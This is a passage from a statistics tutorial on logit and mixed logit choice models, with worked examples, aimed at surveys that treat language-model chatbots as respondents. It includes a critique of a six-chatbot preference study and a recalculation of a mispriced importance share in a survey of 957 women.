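Here *x*<sub>tj</sub> is the list of attribute values for option *j* in task *t*, *β*′*x*<sub>tj</sub> is its systematic utility *V*, and *y*<sub>tj</sub> is 1 if the respondent picked the option and 0 otherwise. *Maximum likelihood estimation* looks for the coefficients that make *LL* as high as possible. At that point its slope is zero in every direction:

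$$\sum_t\sum_j \left(y_{tj}-P_{tj}\right)x_{tj}=0$$

The number of accurate services the respondent picked equals the number that the fitted probabilities predict. The same holds for empathetic services, fast services and the total price of the picks. Maximising the likelihood therefore means adjusting the coefficients until the logit reproduces all these totals.

In the simplest case, the two services in each of 100 tasks differ only in empathy, and the respondent picks the empathetic one in 73 tasks. The log-likelihood is −69.3 if the empathy coefficient is 0, −58.3 if it is 1 and −66.7 if it is 2. It peaks at ln(73/27), or about 0.99, where the fitted probability of picking the empathetic service equals the observed share, 0.73. A sharper peak means a more precise estimate. Here the standard error is 0.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 1.44 if the 100 answers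 are independent.

### Adding a third option

In a multinomial logit, the odds between two options depend only on those two:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{V_A-V_B}$$

Adding a third option, or improving it, leaves the ratio unchanged. Economists call this property *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), and it can produce strange predictions. In the earlier example, respondents pick service A over service B 52.5% of the time. Suppose a service C is launched that is identical to A except for its name. We would expect C to take its customers from A and hardly any from B. But the logit keeps the odds between A and B the same, so it predicts 34% each for A and C and cuts B's share from 47.5% to 31%.

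Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem. The textbook chapter *Nested Logit Model* gives a more realistic example. When a light rail service attracts more riders, the multinomial logit predicts that most of the new riders used to drive alone, but the evidence suggests that most would come from buses and carpools.

A survey with two options per task cannot test IIA, because respondents never see A and B with a third option present. Buchanan and Foster could test it only because they added a third portfolio. A two-option survey can still test a related restriction. If a respondent chooses A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with the same odds, the multinomial logit implies odds of 4 to 1 for A over C. If the observed odds are far from that, the model is wrong.

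### Letting the coefficients vary

A *mixed logit* gives each respondent their own coefficients, drawn from a distribution that the researcher estimates. In studies of language models, researchers usually treat each run as a respondent, but this does not establish that runs form a population with varying tastes.

Suppose the empathy coefficient follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16% of respondents have a negative coefficient and dislike empathy. In a pair that differs only in empathy, a respondent at the mean picks the empathetic service 73% of the time. The average across the whole population is lower, about 70%, because the logit curve flattens towards the top. A respondent with a coefficient of 2 picks empathy 88% of the time, 15 points more than the respondent at the mean, but one with a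 coefficient of 0 picks it 50% of the time, 23 points less.

The researcher does not know any respondent's coefficients. As Choice Modelling Academy's *Mixed Logit* (2025) explains, estimation still requires a probability for the choices in the data, so the researcher averages over all the places in the distribution where the person could be. If respondent *n* completes *T* tasks and picks option *i*<sub>t</sub> in task *t*, the probability of the whole sequence of answers is

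$$P_n(\theta)=\int\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{\beta' x_{n t i_t}}}{\sum_j e^{\beta' x_{n t j}}}\right] f(\beta\mid\theta)\,d\beta$$

The fraction is the ordinary logit probability of one answer, given a particular *β*. The product gives the probability of all *T* answers for that *β*. The integral averages the product over the distribution *f*, whose parameters *θ* are the means and standard deviations. The log-likelihood is the sum of ln *P*<sub>n</sub>(*θ*) over respondents.

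The product is inside the integral because a respondent keeps the same coefficients from one task to the next. If it were outside, the model would treat each answer as coming from a new respondent. Statistical packages offer both versions, so it is easy to fit the wrong one by accident. Stata's *Models for panel data*, for example, describes a separate command for sequences of choices.

Revelt and Train (1998) point out in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices* that a mixed logit doesn't have the IIA property. If some respondents care a lot about accuracy and others about empathy, a new accurate service takes most of its share from the existing accurate one. Researchers can also add an *error component*, a random term that several options share. Tate, Longo and colleagues (2025) used one in *A Stated Preference Study to Explore Market-Based Instruments to Reduce Car Usage* to capture the correlation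 within each person's answers. In their study, 773 car owners in Belfast chose between two transport policies and the status quo.

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show which distribution to use or how complicated it must be. They also assume that respondents maximise some utility, so a good fit to a language model's answers doesn't prove that the language model maximises one.

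### Simulating the integral

The integral usually has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it by simulation, as Train describes in the standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. In this method, called *maximum simulated likelihood*, the program draws a set of coefficients from the distribution and computes the product of logits for a respondent's answers. It repeats this for many draws and averages the results. It then sums the logarithms of these averages across respondents and searches for the means and standard deviations that give the highest total.

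Ordinary random draws tend to clump, so most researchers use *Halton draws*, which spread more evenly. The simplest Halton sequence begins with 1/2, then adds the quarters 1/4 and 3/4, then the eighths. Each number between 0 and 1 corresponds to a value *z* of the standard normal distribution, and the empathy coefficient in the example is 1 + *z*. The first seven draws already give a fair approximation for a pair that differs only in empathy:

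| Halton number | *z* | Empathy coefficient | Probability of picking empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.731 |
| 1/4 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.581 |
| 3/4 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.842 |
| 1/8 | −1.15 | −0.15 | 0.462 |
| 5/8 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 0.789 |
| 3/8 | −0.32 | 0.68 | 0.664 |
| 7/8 | 1.15 | 2.15 | 0.896 |
| **Average** | | | **0.709** |

The exact value is 0.697. A second random coefficient would use a sequence built on thirds, and a third would use one built on fifths.

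When the program tries a new mean or standard deviation, it keeps the same values of *z* and recalculates only the coefficients. Fresh draws at every step would make the log-likelihood fluctuate randomly, which McFadden and Train call "chatter", and the program could not determine whether the new mean or standard deviation was better.

Too few draws also bias the result. The simulated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. If the true probability is 0.5 and the simulation gives 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, the average logarithm is −0.714 instead of −0.693. The bias shrinks as the number of draws grows, but McFadden and Train show that it becomes negligible only if the number of draws increases faster than the square root of the sample size. Dieteren and colleagues used 500 Halton draws and restarted the estimation from several points to check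 that the results were stable.

Mixed logit standard errors can be far too small when a researcher uses few simulation draws and the usual formula. McFadden and Train re-examined a mixed logit of 4,654 people choosing among six vehicles. For the standard deviation of the luggage-space coefficient, the usual formula gave a standard error of 1.05 with 50 draws and 1.25 with 250. A robust formula that accounts for simulation noise gave 2.77 with 50 draws and 1.66 with 250.

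An alternative is *hierarchical Bayes* estimation, which Jin and colleagues used in their travel study. It simulates the range of plausible parameter values and doesn't have to find the peak of the likelihood, which can be difficult with many random coefficients.

### Choosing a distribution and reading it

Revelt and Train, in *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, show how to read the means and standard deviations together. They analysed 6,081 choices between refrigerators by 401 customers of a Californian electricity company. Some of the efficient refrigerators came with a rebate. Apart from the money it saved, the rebate had a mean coefficient of 0.02, which was not significantly different from zero. An analyst who looked only at the mean would conclude that customers didn't care about rebates as such. But the standard deviation was 1.30, so about half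 the customers saw a rebate as a point in the product's favour and about half saw it as a warning sign. For the offer of a loan, the standard deviation was 0.28 with a standard error of 0.48, which is no evidence that customers differed at all. (Some programs print negative standard deviations. The sign means nothing, because the normal distribution is symmetric.)

A normal distribution always implies that some respondents have a coefficient with the "wrong" sign. In the refrigerator study, the coefficient on annual energy savings had a mean of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so about 9% of customers apparently preferred smaller savings. Revelt and Train suggest that some customers may have distrusted large savings claims, or that the 9% may simply result from assuming a normal distribution.

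If the direction of a preference is certain, researchers can use a *lognormal* distribution, which allows only positive values. They first reverse the sign of any attribute that people dislike. Jin and colleagues did this for travel time, used normal distributions for the general appeal of cars, taxis and shared vehicles, and kept the cost coefficients fixed. Fixing the cost coefficient makes willingness to pay easier to compute, because a ratio of two random coefficients can take extreme values.

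Lognormal results are harder to interpret because programs report the mean and standard deviation of the coefficient's *logarithm*. In one of the four data sets of Jin and colleagues, these were −3.00 and 1.49 for time spent in the vehicle. The median coefficient is then *e*<sup>−3.00</sup>, or about 0.05. The mean is *e*<sup>−3.00 + 1.49²/2</sup>, or about 0.15. It is three times the median because a few respondents with very strong preferences raise it. A paper could report either number as the "average" preference.

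The estimated share of respondents who dislike an attribute also depends on the distribution assumed for its coefficient. In *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, a study of how households choose electricity suppliers, Revelt and Train (1999) fitted uniform and triangular distributions as well as the normal. The uniform and triangular distributions are bounded, which makes extreme values less likely. If the empathy coefficient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the share with a negative coefficient is 16% under a normal distribution, about 17.5% under a triangular one, 21% under a uniform one and zero under a lognormal one. The choice among the first three makes little difference. The lognormal allows only positive coefficients, so it is a poor choice for finding out whether any runs of a language model dislike empathy.

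### Why one answer per respondent is not enough

In the example, 70% of all answers favour the empathetic service. A multinomial logit with an empathy coefficient of 0.83 for everyone predicts the same 70%. If each respondent answered only one such task, the researcher could not tell the two apart. With two tasks per respondent, the predictions differ:

| Picks of the empathetic service | Everyone has a coefficient of 0.83 | Coefficients vary (mean 1, standard deviation 1) |
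|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 48.5% | 51.9% |
| One task | 42.3% | 35.6% |
| Neither task | 9.2% | 12.5% |

When tastes vary between respondents, more of them give the same answer twice. After ten tasks, about 12% would have picked empathy every time, compared with less than 3% if everyone had the same coefficient. So the estimate of the standard deviation depends mainly on how strongly each respondent's answers are correlated across tasks. In the mixed logit, this correlation arises only because each respondent has the same coefficients in every task, since the random terms are independent across tasks.

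Single answers contain a little information about how tastes vary when the tasks differ. If tastes for empathy vary, the choice probabilities move closer to one half, but only in tasks where the services differ in empathy. McFadden and Train built a test on this idea and tried it on simulated data, with 1,000 single choices among three options. In one experiment, each half of the population had a different coefficient on one attribute. At the 5% significance level, the test detected the difference in only 8.2% of the trials, hardly more than the 5% expected if there were no difference. In another experiment, half the population cared only about one attribute and half only about the other, and the test still detected the difference in only 40% of the trials.

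Anything that makes one respondent's answers resemble each other can inflate the standard deviation. If all the tasks in a run share a conversation and the language model keeps its later answers consistent with its first, that consistency will show up in the mixed logit as a difference in taste between runs.

### Why raw coefficients are not comparable

*The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter, gives the variance of the random term as

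$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=\frac{\pi^2}{6\mu^2}$$

where *μ* is the scale parameter. A large *μ* means little randomness. The choice probabilities depend only on the product *μβ*, so doubling every taste coefficient has the same effect on choices as doubling *μ*. No amount of data can separate the two. Programs therefore set *μ* to 1, and the coefficient they print is really the product of scale and taste.

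Suppose two language models take the chatbot survey and give these results:

| Attribute | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Empathy | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Speed | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Price (per dollar) | −0.02 | −0.01 |

X and Y both weight accuracy twice as heavily as empathy and four times as heavily as speed. Y's coefficients are half the size of X's because its answers follow the attributes less consistently, not because it cares half as much about empathy. Temperature alone could produce this difference, since dividing the logits of the answer letters by a temperature of 2 halves every coefficient. Setting both models to the same temperature doesn't make the coefficients comparable, because the models' logits can already differ in size.

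Switching from a multinomial to a mixed logit also changes the scale of the coefficients. In the example with varying tastes, the empathy coefficient was 0.83 in the multinomial logit and had a mean of 1 in the mixed logit. The multinomial estimate was smaller because differences between respondents become part of the noise in that model.

To test whether two sets of coefficients differ in more than scale, researchers use a two-step test that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed in 1993. Jin and colleagues applied a version for mixed logit. For a multinomial logit, the researcher first fits each data set separately and adds the two log-likelihoods. The researcher then pools the data, fits one shared set of coefficients, and multiplies all the attribute values in the second data set by the single number that gives the best fit. That number is the second data set's relative scale. If the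 pooled model fits much worse than the separate models, the tastes differ. If it doesn't, the researcher pools the data again without the multiplier to test whether the scales are also equal.

Suppose the separate fits for X and Y have a total log-likelihood of −920, the pooled fit with a relative scale has −922, and the pooled fit without one has −935. Twice the drop from the separate fits to the pooled fit with a relative scale is 4. With four coefficients, this is below the 5% cut-off of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom, so there is no good evidence of different tastes. Twice the drop between the two pooled fits is 26, far above the cut-off of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, so the scales differ. If the first test had found different tastes, the second would have been meaningless, because the ratio between the two sets of coefficients would vary across attributes.

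### When no finite coefficients fit best

If the respondent picks the empathetic service in all 100 tasks, the log-likelihood is −31.3 with an empathy coefficient of 1, −0.67 with 5 and −0.005 with 10. As the coefficient grows, the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero without reaching a peak. This is *perfect separation*, where some combination of attributes predicts every choice. The program stops at a large coefficient that depends on its settings, usually with a very large standard error.

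McFadden and Train discuss a closely related problem, in which the fit keeps improving as all the coefficients grow. They considered it rarely a practical concern, because any real specification omits something that affects people's choices, which keeps the coefficients finite. That argument is reasonable for a survey of car buyers but less reassuring for a language model at temperature zero, which may apply a simple rule to a few attributes without ever deviating from it. A logit for temperature-zero answers, such as the one Reusens and colleagues fitted to hotel choices, has finite coefficients only if no weighting of the attributes predicts every answer.

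Separation can also hide the direction of a preference. In the four-task design from the discussion of D-error, every task pairs an accurate service with an inaccurate one. At temperature zero, a respondent with an accuracy coefficient of 2 and an empathy coefficient of 1 picks the accurate service every time. So does one with the same accuracy coefficient but an empathy coefficient of −1, who dislikes empathy. The answers show only that accuracy matters more than empathy.

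Repeating the same tasks at temperature zero only duplicates these answers. Giving the options equal accuracy or an offsetting price difference, which makes dominated tasks more informative, also helps here. Sampling at temperature 1 can help if the logit gaps are small enough for both letters to appear. With an open-weight model, the researcher can avoid the problem by regressing the logit gap between the letters directly on the attributes. Statistical penalties that favour small coefficients also give finite estimates, but the size of those estimates then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

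### Measuring fit

The most common measure of fit is *McFadden's pseudo-R²*:

$$R^2_{\text{McF}}=1-\frac{LL(\hat\beta)}{LL(0)}$$

*LL*(0) is the log-likelihood with all coefficients at zero, when every option is equally likely. Some programs instead use a baseline that matches the overall share of each option, so the report should state which baseline it uses. The measure is 0 if the attributes explain nothing and approaches 1 if they predict every choice with certainty.

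McFadden's pseudo-R² has lower values than the R² of an ordinary regression. For the respondent who picked empathy in 73 of 100 tasks, it is 1 − 58.3/69.3, or 0.16, even if the logit describes that respondent perfectly. Revelt and Train's refrigerator model had a value of 0.46. For the vehicle study that McFadden and Train re-examined, the published log-likelihood gives only about 0.12 against a baseline of six equally likely vehicles, although the mixed logit fitted significantly better than a multinomial one.

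A higher pseudo-R² doesn't necessarily mean that a study has measured preferences better. Pseudo-R² rises with scale, so the same language model gets a higher value at a lower temperature. Under perfect separation, it approaches 1 even though the coefficients become useless. It also rises when the survey contains many dominated pairs, because the answers to those pairs are easy to predict.

A tougher check is to fit the coefficients on some of the tasks and predict the answers to the rest. The researcher should hold back both orders of each pair together. If one order is in the fitting data and the other in the test data, the test partly measures whether the language model chooses the same service in both orders. It also helps to compare the predictions with those of a simple rule such as "pick the more accurate service".

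The share of correct predictions is easy to understand but doesn't reflect the size of the coefficients. In pairs that differ only in empathy, coefficients of 1 and 10 both predict the empathetic service every time and are right in 73% of cases. The average log-probability of the held-out answers is −0.58 for a coefficient of 1 and −2.7 for a coefficient of 10, which is much worse than the −0.69 of a coin toss. The larger coefficient gives the empathetic service a probability close to 1 in every pair, but about a quarter of the answers favor the other service.

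With a mixed logit, the researcher can also use a respondent's earlier answers to predict the next one. The predicted probability is the joint probability of the earlier answers and the new one, divided by the probability of the earlier answers alone. In the empathy example, the probability of picking the empathetic service is 0.70 for a new respondent, 0.78 for one who has picked it twice, and 0.50 for one who has rejected it twice. Revelt and Train tested this method in their electricity study by holding back each customer's last choice, and found that its predictions were far more accurate than those from the population distribution alone.

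Estimates of a respondent's coefficients become more accurate with more tasks. In simulated data with three options per task, Revelt and Train compared each customer's estimated coefficients with the true ones. The average error was 0.8 with no information about the customer, 0.72 after one choice, about 0.45 after ten and 0.25 after fifty. Most of the improvement came within the first ten choices, about as many as a typical human survey includes.

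## Relative importance and the study of six medical chatbots

Logit coefficients come in different units. In the chatbot example, 2.0 is the effect of moving from low to high accuracy and −0.02 is the effect of a single dollar, so a direct comparison makes price look trivial. To put the attributes on a common footing, researchers calculate the *relative importance* of each. They subtract the utility of an attribute's worst level from the utility of its best level, which gives the attribute's *range*, and divide by the sum of all the ranges. *Using discrete choice experiment to investigate public preferences for osteoporosis community-level management* (2025) has the usual formula:

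$$RI_k=\frac{\max\beta_k-\min\beta_k}{\sum_j\left(\max\beta_j-\min\beta_j\right)}$$

Here max *β*<sub>k</sub> and min *β*<sub>k</sub> are the highest and lowest utilities among the levels of attribute *k*. If an attribute has one coefficient per unit, as price does, its range is the size of that coefficient multiplied by the difference between its highest and lowest levels. For prices from $0 to $50, the range is 0.02 × 50 = 1.0.

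| Attribute | Range, prices $0–$50 | Share | Range, prices $0–$100 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.0 | 44% | 2.0 | 36% |
| Empathy | 1.0 | 22% | 1.0 | 18% |
| Speed | 0.5 | 11% | 0.5 | 9% |
| Price | 1.0 | 22% | 2.0 | 36% |
| **Total** | **4.5** | | **5.5** | |

The respondent has the same tastes in both surveys and would give up $50 a month for empathy in either. Only the price levels differ, yet price goes from half as important as accuracy to equally important.

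The shares also depend on which attributes the survey includes. Without empathy, the ranges in the $50 survey would sum to 3.5, and accuracy's share would rise from 44% to 57%. Some researchers avoid this by setting the most important attribute to 100 and scaling the others to it. Empathy then scores 50 whether or not the survey includes speed. But the scores still depend on the levels, since price would go from 50 to 100 when its range doubles.

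Some health researchers call the measure *conditional* relative importance, as in *Adolescent and caregiver preferences for juvenile idiopathic arthritis treatment* (2023) and *Factors influencing oncologists' decisions for germline BRCA testing and adjuvant therapy selection* (2026). The longer name is better because a statement such as "accuracy is twice as important as price" holds only for the levels tested in the survey.

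Gonzalez (2019), in *A Guide to Measuring and Interpreting Attribute Importance*, adds that importance varies with the method used to elicit preferences and the context of the questions. In *Physician preferences for prescribing Chinese patent medicines during pregnancy* (2026), for example, physicians rated seven attributes directly, and each attribute got between 12% and 16% of the total importance. When importance was calculated from the physicians' choices instead, safety for the fetus got 71% and the physician's own experience with the medicine got 1%. A researcher who asks a chatbot directly what matters to it could get similarly uniform answers.

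Relative importance also doesn't show whether a respondent likes or dislikes an attribute. Empathy gets the same 22% whether its coefficient is 1 or −1. In a mixed logit, where coefficients vary, the order of averaging can therefore change the result. Suppose half the runs have an empathy coefficient of 1 and half have −1. If the researcher averages the coefficients first, empathy has a mean of zero and a share of 0%. If the researcher calculates the shares for each run and then averages them, empathy gets 22%. A study should report which method it used.

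### Odds ratios

Medical journals often print an *odds ratio* next to each coefficient. It equals *e* to the power of the coefficient. When the attribute changes, the odds of picking an option are multiplied by this ratio. The odds ratios in the example are 7.39 for high accuracy, 2.72 for empathy, 1.65 for speed, and 0.98 for each dollar of price, or 0.37 for the full $50.

The same odds ratio of 7.39 produces different changes in probability depending on the starting point, though readers easily mistake it for "seven times as likely". If a respondent would pick an inaccurate service 10% of the time, making it accurate raises that to 45%. The same change raises 50% to 88%, and 90% to about 98.5%.

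Odds ratios are also a poor way to compare chatbots, because they depend on scale. Halving every coefficient replaces each odds ratio with its square root, so the odds ratio for accuracy falls from 7.39 to 2.72. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons between groups of people. Relative importance avoids this problem because halving every coefficient halves both its numerator and its denominator. Language models X and Y from the discussion of scale therefore have identical shares.

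### How certain a share is

A share comes from estimated coefficients, so it needs an uncertainty interval. Let *s*<sub>k</sub> be the share of attribute *k*, *S* the sum of the ranges and *σ*<sub>k</sub> the standard error of the attribute's range. If the errors in the ranges are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

$$SE(s_k)=\frac{1}{S}\sqrt{(1-s_k)^2\sigma_k^2+s_k^2\sum_{j\neq k}\sigma_j^2}$$

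The first term under the root reflects uncertainty about the attribute itself, and the second reflects uncertainty about the other attributes, which affects the share through the denominator.

Suppose each range in the $50 survey has a standard error of 0.25. Accuracy's share then has a standard error of 5.3 percentage points and a 95% interval from 34% to 55%, while empathy's interval runs from 13% to 32%. Empathy's share is twice that of speed, 22% against 11%, but the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 27 points, so the survey can't establish that empathy matters more than speed.

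Errors in a real survey are often correlated, and an attribute with several levels may have a different best level in each sample. Simulation handles both complications:

1. Draw a few thousand sets of coefficients from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with the estimated covariance matrix.
2. Find each attribute's best and worst levels in each set and calculate the shares.
3. Take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two attributes, do the same with the difference between their shares.

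Some papers rank attributes by their *t*-ratios (coefficients divided by standard errors) instead. Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 3 Session 3 A Attribute importance* (2025) rejects this because *t*-ratios measure precision and depend on the number of choices. With four times as many independent answers, every *t*-ratio in the example would roughly double, while the expected shares would stay the same. This mistake is easy to make with a chatbot because additional answers are inexpensive.

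### The survey of 957 women

Wang, Min and colleagues publish enough detail in their survey on health chatbots for anyone to recalculate the importance shares. They fitted a conditional logit, which has the same form here as the multinomial logit described earlier. They found that the practical usefulness of the information ("information utility") was the most important attribute, at 28.12%, followed by accuracy at 24.37%. The monthly fee accounted for only 2.46%, and they describe cost as relatively unimportant.

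That last figure is almost certainly a mistake. The fee had a single coefficient of −0.095, and the calculation uses 0.095 as the fee's range, but 0.095 is the effect of only one yuan. The paper's own estimate that women would pay about 9.9 yuan for full accuracy relies on this per-yuan effect, since it divides 0.940 by 0.095. Fees ran from 0 to 20 yuan, so the range should be 1.9. The table shows the published shares next to shares recalculated with that range.

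| Attribute | Published range | Published share | Corrected range | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | 1.085 | 28.1% | 1.085 | 19.2% |
| Accuracy | 0.940 | 24.4% | 0.940 | 16.6% |
| Ease of understanding | 0.907 | 23.5% | 0.907 | 16.0% |
| Type of content | 0.751 | 19.5% | 0.751 | 13.3% |
| Monthly fee | 0.095 | 2.5% | 1.900 | 33.6% |
| Background data collection | 0.080 | 2.1% | 0.080 | 1.4% |

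The fee moves from second-to-last to first. Its lead over information utility is more than four standard errors if the errors are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The recalculation assumes that each additional yuan has the same effect.

Other studies handle price correctly in different ways. The review *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening* (2022) multiplied each continuous coefficient by the range of its levels. The Finnish study *Willingness to Pay for Implementation of an Environmentally Friendly Pharmaceutical Policy* (2022) gave continuous attributes no importance share. In *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated price as separate levels when they calculated importance. Their survey of 340 young adults used the same five fees,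 from 0 to 20 yuan, and price accounted for 30.24% of total importance. The other attributes were different, so this doesn't confirm the recalculated 33.6%, but it makes 2.46% look even less plausible.

The women's answers also show how much accuracy's measured importance can depend on the levels a survey includes. Relative to 60% accuracy, the coefficients were 0.561 for 70%, 0.511 for 80%, 0.637 for 90% and 0.940 for 100%. More than half of the total effect came from the step from 60% to 70%. If the survey had covered only 70% to 90% and the coefficients had stayed the same, accuracy would have seemed a minor concern, with a range of 0.126 and a share of under 3%.

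Even the published order of the top three attributes is uncertain, since the data are consistent with any order. Information utility leads accuracy by 0.145, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.21 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Ease of understanding is almost level with accuracy.

At the bottom of the table, the coefficient for not collecting background data was 0.080 with a standard error of 0.090, which is not significantly different from zero. The attribute still gets a positive share of importance because a range can't be negative. With that standard error, an attribute with no effect would show a range of about 0.07 on average. This upward bias grows with the number of levels. If the levels have similar, independent errors, a five-level attribute with no effect shows about twice the range of a two-level one.

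### What the six-chatbot study reports

Yi and colleagues used relative importance to study the preferences of chatbots, which served as the respondents. They submitted their study to JMIR Publications, a publisher of digital health journals, in March 2026. The abstract doesn't list the study's seven attributes together, but it mentions seven features: empathetic and psychosocial support, diagnostic accuracy, clear and feasible treatment suggestions, quality of communication, response time, privacy and cost. They ran the experiment 150 times on each chatbot, fitted mixed logit models, and derived coefficients, relative importance, odds ratios and utilities.

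According to the abstract, the chatbots had strong positive preferences for empathetic support, accurate diagnosis and clear treatment suggestions. The coefficients for response time and privacy were smaller. The chatbots differed in what they emphasised most:

| Chatbot | Developer | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Cost |
| Gemini | Google | Diagnostic accuracy |
| Grok | xAI | Communication and emotional support |
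| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Communication and emotional support |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Clarity of treatment suggestions |
| Wenxinyiyan (Ernie Bot) | Baidu | Cost and precision of treatment |

Yi and colleagues add that willingness to pay "corroborated" these differences, but it is a ratio of the same coefficients, so it isn't independent evidence.

The abstract gives no coefficients, importance shares, levels, prompts or model versions, so nobody can repeat the check that exposed the price error in the women's survey. If the six-chatbot study used a per-unit price coefficient in the same way, the importance of cost for ChatGPT and Wenxinyiyan would depend on whether the survey measured price in dollars or hundreds of dollars. Without the levels, it is also hard to say what "emphasised cost" means, because a chatbot may have avoided a price ten times higher than the alternative or one only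 slightly higher.

Using a mixed logit also raises the question of whether 150 repetitions amount to 150 respondents. Reusens and colleagues consider a mixed logit "not conceptually warranted" for a single language model in a single setting, because there is no population whose tastes could vary.

### Whether choices reveal "internal weights"

Yi and colleagues say their experiment is meant to uncover the chatbots' "underlying algorithmic internal weights". A large language model has billions of weights, but a choice experiment with seven attributes estimates perhaps one or two dozen coefficients. Many different sets of weights could produce the same coefficients, and the coefficients can change with the prompt or the temperature even when the weights stay fixed.

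The phrase could also mean the weights in a decision rule that the chatbot follows, a more modest claim that the answers don't establish either. A chatbot might look at just one attribute in each task, chosen at random, and pick the option that is better on it. If it looked at accuracy more often than at empathy, a logit model would give accuracy the larger coefficient. The coefficients would look like the result of weighing the attributes, although the chatbot never traded one against another.

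*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) took a more careful approach in testing the advice of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Doubao, on painful nerve damage from diabetes. The investigators recorded the version shown in each interface, the language and the date of each query. They limited their conclusions to the products available at that time and declined to infer model weights or training data. A choice experiment could word its conclusions the same way. Its coefficients summarise how one product answered one survey on particular dates, which is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on that product.

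### Whether the differences survive a change of levels

Presumably all six chatbots saw the same levels, but comparisons between them still depend on which levels were used. Suppose chatbot P has the coefficients from the running example, and chatbot Q has the same ones except that its price coefficient is −0.03 per dollar instead of −0.02.

| Price levels in the survey | P: accuracy | P: price | Q: accuracy | Q: price |
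|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0–$50 | **44%** | 22% | **40%** | 30% |
| $0–$75 | **40%** | 30% | 35% | **39%** |
| $0–$150 | 31% | **46%** | 25% | **56%** |

With the narrowest range, both chatbots put accuracy first, and with the widest, both put price first. With the middle range, P emphasises accuracy and Q emphasises price, the kind of contrast Yi and colleagues report between Gemini and ChatGPT. The claim that "Gemini prioritises accuracy and ChatGPT prioritises cost" could therefore be true in one survey and false in another, even if neither chatbot changed.

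The weight of price relative to accuracy can still be compared between chatbots. In every row, this ratio is 1.5 times as high for Q as for P. If it is reliably higher for ChatGPT than for Gemini, the chatbots themselves differ, at least when the effect of price is linear. The comparison is weaker for attributes described in words, because two chatbots may interpret "high empathy" differently.

The abstract calls the differences between chatbots significant but doesn't name the test. A convincing test would give an interval for the difference in a ratio or share between two chatbots. With seven attributes, the average share is only 14%, so the top attribute may be just a few points ahead of the next one. Six chatbots with identical preferences could then show several different top attributes by chance. Some of the reported variation may well be real, but the labels attached to individual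 chatbots need much more support than the abstract provides.

### Empathy and the neglect of "humanistic dimensions"

The results include empathetic and psychosocial support among the chatbots' strongest preferences. Yet Yi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots put too much weight on technical proficiency and practical advice and neglect "humanistic dimensions", particularly privacy and fluent communication. These statements seem to conflict, since most readers would count empathy as a humanistic dimension.

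The conclusion may refer only to privacy and communication. This reading is consistent with privacy's coefficient, which was one of the smaller ones, but less consistent with the study's report that Grok and DeepSeek, two of the six chatbots, focused on communication.

A small coefficient isn't evidence of neglect without some standard for how large it should be, and one possible standard is what patients want. In the women's survey, background data collection had no significant effect, so a low weight on privacy would not set chatbots apart from those respondents. However, the data collection in that survey covered only questions and answers, and women might object more to a chatbot that collected medical records.

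Three of the researchers on the six-chatbot study also worked on a survey of 713 adults in Hong Kong. Yim, Chung and colleagues report in *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* (2026) that diagnostic accuracy was the most influential attribute. If the chatbots put great weight on accuracy, they may simply resemble patients. The survey's attributes also included waiting time, cost and whether a human, an AI or both conducted the consultation. They did not include privacy or empathy, so the survey can't show how much weight either deserves.

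The reported results support a narrower conclusion, that privacy counted for less than empathy, accuracy and clear treatment suggestions at the levels tested.

### Why the chatbots' shares and the women's shares are not comparable

Comparing the women's 24.37% for accuracy with a chatbot's share for diagnostic accuracy can't show which gives accuracy more weight, because the shares are calculated over different sets of attributes. The women's survey had six attributes and the chatbots' had seven. The women's survey had no attribute for empathy or response time, and the chatbots' attributes, as far as the abstract shows, did not include type of content. A different list changes every share even when preferences are identical, as in the example where dropping empathy raised accuracy from 44% to 57%.

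Attributes with similar names may not match either. "Response accuracy" ranged from 60% to 100% in the women's survey, while a survey of chatbots that used "low" and "high" would cover an unknown range of percentages. The price error also affects the women's published shares, raising accuracy's share from about 17% to 24%.

For a fair comparison, a researcher could give the chatbots the women's survey in Chinese, with the same 24 tasks, levels and option to decline. The shares would then have the same denominator, and differences in scale would cancel out. The fee would still be a problem, because the women could imagine paying 20 yuan a month from their own income, but a chatbot has no income.

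## Willingness to pay when the respondent has no money

*Willingness to pay* is the price increase that would exactly cancel the benefit of an improvement in an attribute. Unlike relative importance, it doesn't depend on the price levels in the survey.

### Turning coefficients into money

Suppose an attribute improves by one unit while the price rises by *w*. Utility then changes by *β*<sub>k</sub> + *β*<sub>price</sub>*w*. The respondent is exactly as well off as before if this change is zero, which gives

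$$w = -\frac{\beta_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}}$$

With coefficients of 2.0 for accuracy and −0.02 per dollar, accuracy is worth $100 a month. Empathy is worth $50 and speed $25.

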